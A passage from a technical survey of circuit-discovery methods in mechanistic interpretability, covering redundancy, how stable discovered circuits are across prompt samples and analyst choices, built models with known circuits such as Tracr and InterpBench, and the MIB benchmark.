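Chen and colleagues then modified three search methods to combine noising with denoising. They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks, which were IOI, completing a year, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were about as sufficient as the noising-only ones, except with EAP, where they were clearly more sufficient. However, the damage from removal is the simpler measure of completeness, so these results mainly show that the combined circuits are more necessary.

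Denoising also misses backups that were idle on the ordinary prompt, because it restores the output a head had on that prompt, and an idle head's output contributes nothing. It can find parallel routes that are both active, but finding a dormant backup takes a conditional removal like the one Gong and colleagues used.

A component can also have a small effect without any redundancy. In the circuit Qwen3-4B uses to learn made-up labels, Gao and Gao found that removing any single *reader* head, which copies labels from matching examples, reduced the margin of 1.3 by at most 0.09. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads did not lower it. Twenty small effects could add up to this much, so the result fits an ADDER gate. For the IOI name movers and their backups, the effect of removing both together was almost twice the sum of the separate effects,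 as we would expect from an OR gate.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

When a set is small, researchers can test all its subsets. *Circuit Condensation* reports doing this for 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, after further training had concentrated each behaviour in fewer edges. In circuits of up to eight edges, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. In the largest circuit for the docstring task, removing a single edge never lowered accuracy by that much.

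Yavuz's second study applied exhaustive testing to neurons. It built on a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz built similar groups in the smaller models Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

The questions each required two facts. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then his father's killer, Scar. Simba is the *bridge*. Of 20 such chains, Yavuz kept those for which the model knew both facts, answered the combined question correctly and preferred the answer to the bridge by at least 1 logit. This left 11, 11 and 10 chains for the three models. The experiment then had four steps:

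1. Run the model on the question about the bridge alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and record its neurons' activations at the last token.
2. Estimate how much copying each activation into the two-step question would favour the bridge, and measure the actual effect for the 300 highest-ranked neurons.
3. Select the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
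4. Copy the activations of every subset of these 12 neurons, 4,096 in all, and count a *flip* when the model prefers the bridge to the answer.

The full group flipped the answer in 28 of the 32 chains, and 12 random neurons from the same layers never did. In 26 chains, the text that the model then generated began with the bridge. But the full group was rarely necessary:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
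|---|---|---|---|
| Chains the full group flips | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, all flipped chains | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A single neuron was enough to flip the answer in 8 of the 28 flipped chains. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. The models still differed on the seven questions that all three could answer, with such pairs in one, four and five chains respectively.

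Because Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons, the smallest flipping subset is the smallest possible among those 12, though not necessarily in the whole model. The selection of those 12 favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also corrected an early version of the analysis that removed only one neuron at a time, which can establish only local minimality.

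The disjoint subsets seem to be partly redundant. If the neurons' effects added up, two separate subsets could each flip the answer only if their combined effect was more than twice the model's initial margin. The full group's median effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin, depending on the model. So in several chains, either the subsets' effects overlapped or other neurons in the group had the opposite effect. Overlap is more likely, because a subset's effect was generally smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects.

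Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense, since a small change is enough to flip a narrow preference. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, and the margin varied with the question, so the pattern needs a new test.

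The study is also small, with at most 11 chains per model and only one random group for each. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their logits and did not check what text the model generated with them. For the *Lion King* chain in Qwen, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons. All produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint. Rounding errors of up to 0.5 logits could also have caused some narrow flips.

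The neurons were at least specific to their questions. The same group had a similar pattern of effects on rephrasings, but when Yavuz tested it on other chains, using activations from those chains' own bridge questions, the median effect was only 9% to 18% of the margin. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question into a chain's own group removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" and doesn't require any information about Simba.

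Overwriting neurons to produce "Simba" also differs from finding the neurons that normally produce "Scar". The study shows which neurons are enough to change the answer, but those neurons may not be necessary for the original answer.

### Sufficient without being complete

Chang and Bergen point out that a circuit may reproduce the model's output perfectly even though the model would behave the same without it. Removal tests can rule this out if the behaviour fails without the circuit but survives when we remove similar, randomly chosen components instead.

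Chen and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient set contains every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. Adding the other OR inputs would make the explanation larger without improving its score. The smallest set whose removal disables every gate contains all the OR and ADDER inputs but only one input of each AND gate. A complete explanation therefore has to be larger than either test requires.

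The search also has to choose arbitrarily which inputs to omit. A circuit with ten separate two-input OR gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small sufficient sets, and the sufficiency score does not favour any of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for IOI that both had perfect accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their combined members.

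## Whether a repeated search finds the same set

A redundant model can have many equally small sufficient sets, so two searches may return different ones. The results can differ because the second search uses new prompts or other settings of the same method, or because another analyst makes different but equally defensible choices. Researchers usually measure the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of members that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges if the index is 0.8 and 67% if it is 0.5.

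### A new sample of prompts

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem of statistical estimation. The quantity to estimate is an edge's average effect over all prompts that belong to the task:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big].$$

Here S is the change in the task score when the model reads the prompt x but edge e carries its value from the corrupted prompt x′. Researchers can only estimate this average from a sample, and selecting the top edges magnifies small errors, because a small error can move an edge across the cutoff and so into or out of the circuit.

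The exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small was computed on individual prompts, for IOI and for the task of completing a year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, and with EAP's gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the error. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit. Their true average effects are 1.00 and 0.95, and their effects vary independently from prompt to prompt. If the standard deviations are half the means, a sample of 100 prompts ranks the edges in the wrong order 23% of the time. If the standard deviations equal the means, this rises to 36%, but with 10,000 prompts the order is almost never wrong. Consistent with this, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in vision transformers the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily with the size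 of the dataset.

To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, which imitates a new sample by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% are left out. They made 100 such datasets, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared every pair of circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each.

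| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
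| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

One tentatively proposed criterion for stability requires a circuit to have a mean index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for verb agreement passes, and with the standard settings that circuit has a single edge.

Strangely, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, even if particular edges vary. But the circuits in the two experiments also differed in how well they matched the full model. The answers from Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets. With such a gap in quality, the circuits' stability may well differ for other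 reasons, such as their size.

How much a circuit's instability matters depends on what the circuit is used for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to construct *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two different samples of examples had edge sets with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. The steering vectors hardly changed (their cosine similarity was at least 0.90), because each vector averages over many features. The instability therefore matters less for steering the model than for explaining it edge by edge.

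### Reducing the variation with CEAP

Part of the instability comes from EAP-IG's scores, which multiply an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes CEAP, or conductance-based EAP, which instead multiplies the gradient at each step between the corrupted and the ordinary input by the change in activation over that step. If a_k is the activation at point k, g_k is the gradient there, and there are K steps, the two scores are

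$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

The paper illustrates the difference with an example of two edges. As the input moves in three equal steps, the first edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge's true effect is therefore 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. The second edge's activation rises by 1 in every step with a gradient of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and EAP-IG gets this right. EAP-IG thus ranks the first edge higher although the second has more effect. CEAP gives 2/3 and 1. (The published proof states both EAP-IG scores as three times these values, which does not affect the ranking.)

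CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up, which is only roughly true of a real network. To test its repeatability, the study drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits for three tasks and four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits from CEAP overlapped more than those from EAP-IG, or about as much. They were not consistently more sufficient, so the experiment shows that CEAP is more repeatable, but not that it finds better circuits.

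### When different prompts really use different circuits

A model can use almost disjoint circuits for different templates, as the CEAP study found for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, so the study searched each template separately. A search over mixed templates may return a different circuit whenever the mixture changes, even if it estimates every effect perfectly.

In one example from the study, the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" has a Jaccard index of only 0.126 with the circuit for "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gives the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. When only the first prompt's circuit could respond to the second prompt, the wrong forms received 22 points more probability than the correct ones.

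Such failures are common in larger models too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It tested whether the circuit for one version of a task also worked on another version. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

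Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses "circuit stability" to mean whether a model applies the same circuit throughout a task. Sun split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, and compared the importance rankings of Gemma-2-2B's edges across them. The subtasks formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different group from problems with the longer number second, and swapping the two lengths could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%. A method that returned one circuit for all 64 subtasks would look stable but hide this difference.

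### New settings on the same prompts

Changing a method's settings can alter the circuit it finds even more than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. For IOI, the lowest Jaccard index was 0.071.

The index of 0.071 comes from two circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge out of 14 distinct edges. Both circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts, so this compares two failed explanations. The year task provides better evidence because the circuits' answers differed from the model's on only about 20% of prompts. On that task, changing the averaging method and the replacement values produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with three in common, an index of 0.086.

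A large difference in size also lowers the index. In Llama-3.2-1B, a seven-edge circuit lay inside a 448-edge circuit, but their index was 0.016. Researchers should therefore report the sizes with the overlap, or compare circuits of the same size.

These low figures also understate how much the circuits have in common. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. But few of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so the settings still largely determined which of these edges a researcher would report.

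Even the final cutoff can change the set a great deal. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) started from a single *attribution graph*, which shows how a model's learned features influence one another on one prompt, and changed only the thresholds for keeping nodes and edges. Across nine combinations, the mean index was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh deliberately combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, which lowers the overlap. Otherwise each circuit might contain the next stricter one, and the edges common to all would just be those of the strictest circuit.

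Parekh recommends reporting these common edges as a *consensus circuit*. To test this circuit, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into its nodes. This shifted the output towards that answer 57% as much as copying activations into every node in at least one of the combined circuits, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

### A different analyst

Two analysts rarely differ only in their threshold, so Mahale varied seven choices together for the IOI task in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed that selects the prompts. Mahale fixed the analysis before running the main experiment. Discarding the failed searches left 7,561 circuits to compare, of which 3,218 were distinct.

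Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts for each size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other. Such a pair cannot have an index above 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The low median is therefore weak evidence that analysts find unrelated mechanisms.

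Mahale also asked whether the analysts would describe the model differently. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour is in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread over the model's components. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, produced for 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, produced for 28.5%, was that it is in a few components, mainly in late layers.

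Agreeing on one choice helps only a little. If all analysts used the same metric, the statements would still differ for 59.4% of pairs. If they all used the same random seed, the figure would be 73.1%, so the sample of prompts hardly affected these statements. (They are so coarse that many edges could change without affecting them.)

Size matters far more. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, the layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. But this average includes the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which all produced the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 edges, the full statement differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. This range is more relevant to anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study.

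The searches still agreed more often than chance. At equal size, the full statements differed for 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random ones. For circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, however, random pairs differed less often than discovered pairs, because a random selection of 1,000 edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLP layers and so always produces the same statement.

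Mahale's interest in these statements comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale proposes a criterion for using circuits as evidence in such documents:

1. List the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend.
2. Fix, in published code, how a circuit becomes a statement.
3. Run the search with every combination of choices and find the share π* of the most common statement.
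4. Accept the statement at a tolerance α only if π* is at least 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement needs a share of 80%, about twice its 41.1% here. The criterion is useful because it makes a provider show how much a statement depends on the analyst. But a provider could pass by listing few choices, or by making the statement so vague that every circuit supports it. The share also depends on how many options of each kind the list contains.

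The 73.2% figure applies to one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it. The software lacked optimal ablation, and most of the discovery objectives belonged to the EAP family, so the study provides little evidence about how much analysts would disagree if they used only the best available methods.

### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

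The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Repeating a search on new samples measures variance, but a biased method can make the same mistake every time. For example, EAP misses both heads that feed an OR gate if both are active on every ordinary prompt. All 100 bootstrap circuits would then omit both heads, and the mean Jaccard index could still be a perfect 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly points out that a method could maximise its overlap by always returning the same circuit, whatever the task. Mahale's random circuits of 1,000 edges always produce the same statement, even though they contain no information about how the model performs IOI.

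A stable circuit can also combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed equal numbers of addition problems and prompts such as "Box D contains the", where the model must recall which object is in the box. The circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.17 on the box prompts, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. A search on the mixture returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. Almost all its edges came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. A search on any large new sample with the same mixture would probably return a similar circuit, and the overlap between the two circuits would not show that each one combines two mechanisms.

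Even a proof of stability does not remove this problem. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) deletes random examples from a dataset, searches for a circuit with the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only components that appear in nearly every run. In its main image experiments, each example has a 60% chance of deletion, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs.

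Each example is absent from 60% of the runs, so replacing one example in the dataset can change at most 40% of them. A component that appeared in 95% of the runs would still appear in at least 55%, a majority. With two replacements, both examples are absent from only 36% of the runs, so a majority is no longer certain. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one example, although larger datasets allow higher deletion rates and stronger guarantees.

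The method produces compact circuits, needing 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG to reach the same accuracy for IOI in GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that such circuits provably reflect the concept and not artefacts of the dataset. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, so will every random selection of those photographs, and the search may keep the water-detecting components every time. Their tests on different kinds of data are better evidence that the circuits reflect the concept. On altered prompts from a harder version of IOI, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and the ordinary one 85%.

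Conversely, an unstable circuit may still be correct. In the model with two parallel routes to "Mary", a flawless search for the smallest sufficient set may return {A1, A2} one time and {B1, B2} the next. If it chooses at random, the mean Jaccard index is about 0.5. Always testing the components in the same order would raise the index to 1 without making the explanation more complete. Méloux and colleagues saw a possible sign of such switching in GPT-2 small, where the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values. A few edges close to the cutoff could produce the same pattern.

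Keeping only the parts that every search finds, as Parekh suggests, would leave nothing in this case, because the two routes share no components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that most searches select, but this could still discard one of the routes. If repeated searches return the same few circuits and these overlap little, a researcher should report all of them and test what happens when they are removed together.

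## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Repeated searches can agree on a wrong circuit, so checking whether a circuit is right requires a model whose mechanism we already know. GPT-2 small does not meet this requirement. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that other researchers had found by hand, but their version of the IOI circuit, with 1,041 edges, gives a logit difference of only 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. If a search disagrees with a reference circuit like this, the reference may be wrong. Researchers have therefore built models around mechanisms they chose themselves.

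### Scoring recovery

A search that ranks edges gives a different circuit for every cutoff. At each cutoff, the *true positive rate* is the share of the correct edges that the circuit includes, and the *false positive rate* is the share of the incorrect edges that it includes. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

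When correct edges are rare, a search can have a high AUROC and still return a poor circuit. Suppose that 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are correct, and that a search ranks all 68 at the top, mixed with 1% of the incorrect edges. The AUROC is at least 0.99, but the top group contains 324 incorrect edges, so only 17% of the edges in it are correct. The problem is milder in built models because they have far fewer edges.

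### Models compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit follows directly from the program. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler lists the values that each variable can take, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and assigns the operations to layers. For example, in the model that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", one MLP marks each "x" and one attention head then averages the marks.

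Some parts of a compiled model do nothing. This model has four layers because the architecture alternates attention with MLPs and must start with attention. The first and last layers are idle, so a search should leave them out.

Other parts, like the edge in this model that carries only positions, matter only under some ablations. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position signals in the corrupted inputs before ACDC could recover any component that depends only on position. When ACDC used zeros as replacement values, it recovered this circuit and the list-reversal circuit perfectly at every threshold.

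Compiled models are also unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a compressed version with fewer dimensions. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity of its layer outputs to the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means identical. The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model produced its output.

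### Models trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train new transformers to follow a chosen circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component and combine three penalties:

1. Overwrite an assigned component with its value on another input, make the same swap in the original program, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Overwrite a component that has no assigned step, and penalise any departure from the correct output.
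3. Run the model normally, and penalise wrong answers.

An earlier method lacked the second penalty, and components outside the intended circuit affected the output. InterpBench has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do.

On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC recovered edges significantly better than subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG (p ≈ 0.10), but it did much better than plain EAP. Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP did poorly because training to perfect accuracy left the models with very small gradients. If so, its poor result is partly a side effect of how they built the models.

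The reference circuits also have problems. In the model that copies its input, replacing the value of one component of the "true" circuit with its value from another input never changes the output. A search that correctly drops this component gets a lower score.

A more serious problem appeared when Gupta and colleagues kept only the true circuit and replaced everything else with averages. The true circuit would fail a 90% accuracy threshold in nine of the 16 models. In the model that computes the share of "x", its output was never within 0.05 of the right value, though it was within 0.25 in 84% of cases. Training had replaced the outside components one at a time with values from other inputs, whereas this test replaced them all at once with averages. So either a correct circuit can fail a standard sufficiency test, or the outside components do contribute and the answer key is incomplete.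 When training later models, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random set of the outside components together, half of them on average, to discourage them from acting as backups.

Building such models is not easy either. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs, and only eight of the resulting models passed their checks.

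### A planted word

For explanations made of input tokens, researchers can build the truth into the training data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gives a protocol for testing methods that rank words by importance:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a single word whose presence determines the label.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, set their labels accordingly, and mix them with the original data. Also make a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
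3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixture, and check that they do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
4. Check that the second model really follows the shortcut, by measuring its accuracy on the test set from step 2.
5. Rank the words in each example with the method under test.
6. Count how often the planted word is at the top.

Without step 4, a method could lose marks for omitting a word that the model ignores.

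The same data can test a search for a minimal sufficient set, which should return only the planted word. For this test, the planted word must contradict the rest of the text. If the word "onyx" means "positive" and appears in a glowing review, "wonderful" may also be enough for the prediction, so a set without "onyx" may be correct. In a scathing review that the model calls positive, "onyx" is much more likely to be the only explanation. Even then, finding one decisive word is easier than explaining a decision that rests on weak evidence from many words.

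### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* compares circuit search methods mainly on ordinary trained models, whose correct circuits are unknown. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A private test set for IOI uses names and objects absent from the public data.

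The benchmark summarises each method's sufficiency scores across circuit sizes as CPR (higher is better) and CMD (0 is best). To compare circuits made of edges, nodes or neurons, *MIB* measures size as

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where N_u is the set of neurons in component u and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. A whole node therefore costs as much as all its outgoing edges, which is probably why node-based methods do badly.

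*MIB* also includes one model built with a known IOI circuit. The table compares how well methods recover that circuit with their CMD scores on IOI in two trained models. UGS learns which edges to keep, and IFR follows similarities between activations without intervening on the model.

| Method | AUROC, built model (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
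|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with partner prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Measuring each edge's exact effect gives the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst recovery of the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. Incorrect edges usually ranked above correct ones. *MIB* suggests that using fewer examples and testing each edge separately hurt the method's results, but neither obviously explains such a low AUROC. IFR recovers the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG does, yet its CMD is far worse. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the right edges. But the AUROC comes from a single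 small model, and random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average across all tasks. In the benchmark's 2025 competition, three teams entered eight methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports two main improvements. One team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign. It also reserved part of the circuit for edges that help the answer, and chose the edges by integer programming. Its CMD was at most 0.08 on eight of nine combinations of model and task, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP scored 0.09. That task has only 110 training and 50 test questions. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and had the highest or joint-highest CPR on all three combinations it tried. Its CPR on GPT-2 small was 2.43,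 so its circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported results for RelP, which treats some parts of the model as constant when it computes gradients. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper compared RelP with the original *MIB* results, so the comparison doesn't show whether RelP beats the competition entries.

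### Checking every step of an interpretation

If a trained model has no answer key, researchers can still test more than its final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an interpretation as a program with the same number of steps as the model. One function, α, translates the model's activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. Each step i then has to meet four conditions:

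1. *Prefix equivalence*: after the first i steps, the program's symbols match the model's translated activations.
2. *Component equivalence*: the same holds when the program performs only step i, starting from the model's own translated activations.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if the program performs the first i steps and the model finishes the computation, the output stays the same.
4. *Component replaceability*: the output also stays the same if the program performs only step i.

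Writing T_i(x) for the model's activations after step i and h_i for the program's step, component equivalence requires

$$P\big[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Palumbo and colleagues run each comparison on test inputs and report a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate ε. The prefix conditions are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. Ten steps that are each wrong 5% of the time could together be wrong up to half the time.

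They applied this to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". In their interpretation, the first layer groups the tokens into conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons check whether particular assignments satisfy the whole list, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

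The first step matched on every test formula when order within a condition was ignored. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Error rate (upper limit) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols differ from the neurons' activity | 30.9% | 18.2% |
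| Model's answer changes when the description replaces the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple lists do better on the final output, although the decision trees describe the neurons better. Both replacement figures also depend on the researchers setting each active neuron to 2, even though they counted any activation above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the error rates rose to 13.5% and 24.9%, which suggests that firing strength matters and that neither description captures it.

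The second case was a model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained it as converting the numbers into sines and cosines and combining these with trigonometric identities. The explanation matched the model perfectly, with an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate. But the first two conditions require discrete values, so for the middle step Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error rate was 100%. The perfect match is therefore weak evidence that the model computes those particular values.

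### From built models to trained ones

Success on a built model shows that a method can work. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", and Gupta and colleagues point out that each of their models is tiny and performs only one algorithm. Even among built models, the mechanism is harder to recover when the model is more realistic. ACDC generally scored lower on InterpBench models than on the compiled originals.

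On IOI, replacing a typical component of the built model's circuit changes the answer 99% of the time, and replacing a typical component outside it never does. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using the circuit found by hand, and the medians were 1.4% for components inside the circuit and 0.8% for those outside. Some components outside that circuit had more effect than some inside it. A method that can tell the two groups apart in the built model may therefore be unable to do so in GPT-2 small.

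Methods that learn from built models may have even more trouble with other models. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on the known circuits of 25 models and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. When they stopped it from combining information about neighbouring edges, it still reached 0.926. The network may have partly learned what circuits from Tracr programs look like, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to built models.

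Built models also avoid the main difficulty with minimal sufficient sets, which is that a model can have more than one. Trained models often have backups and parallel routes, but the designers of built models penalise any contribution from outside the chosen circuit, so there should be only one right answer. Researchers could test whether a search finds multiple sets by building models with two complete routes and checking whether it finds both.

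Failure on a built model is more informative, because the test is easier than real use in almost every way. Still, plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench but comes close to the best CMD on several trained models in *MIB*, so Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method which fails on their models will not give faithful results on large ones is too strong in this case. Before counting a failure against a method, we should check for unusually small gradients, an answer key that assumes a different ablation, and components in the key that do nothing. If none of these explains the failure, we have little reason to trust the method on a language model.

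## What matching output says about the mechanism

A built model has one correct circuit by design, but a trained model may have many circuits that reproduce its output. Getting from a good sufficiency score to "this is how the model does it" therefore takes three further assumptions:

1. *Uniqueness*: no other set does as well, or all the sets that do are versions of one mechanism.
2. *Normal use*: the set does the same work in the intact model as it does after the experimenter has replaced everything around it.
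3. *Correct description*: the researcher's account of what each member computes is right.

The score doesn't test any of these. For example, a circuit of backup heads can score well even though the intact model hardly uses those heads, which violates normal use. Uniqueness is the easiest to check because we can list every circuit in a small enough network.

### Every explanation of a small network

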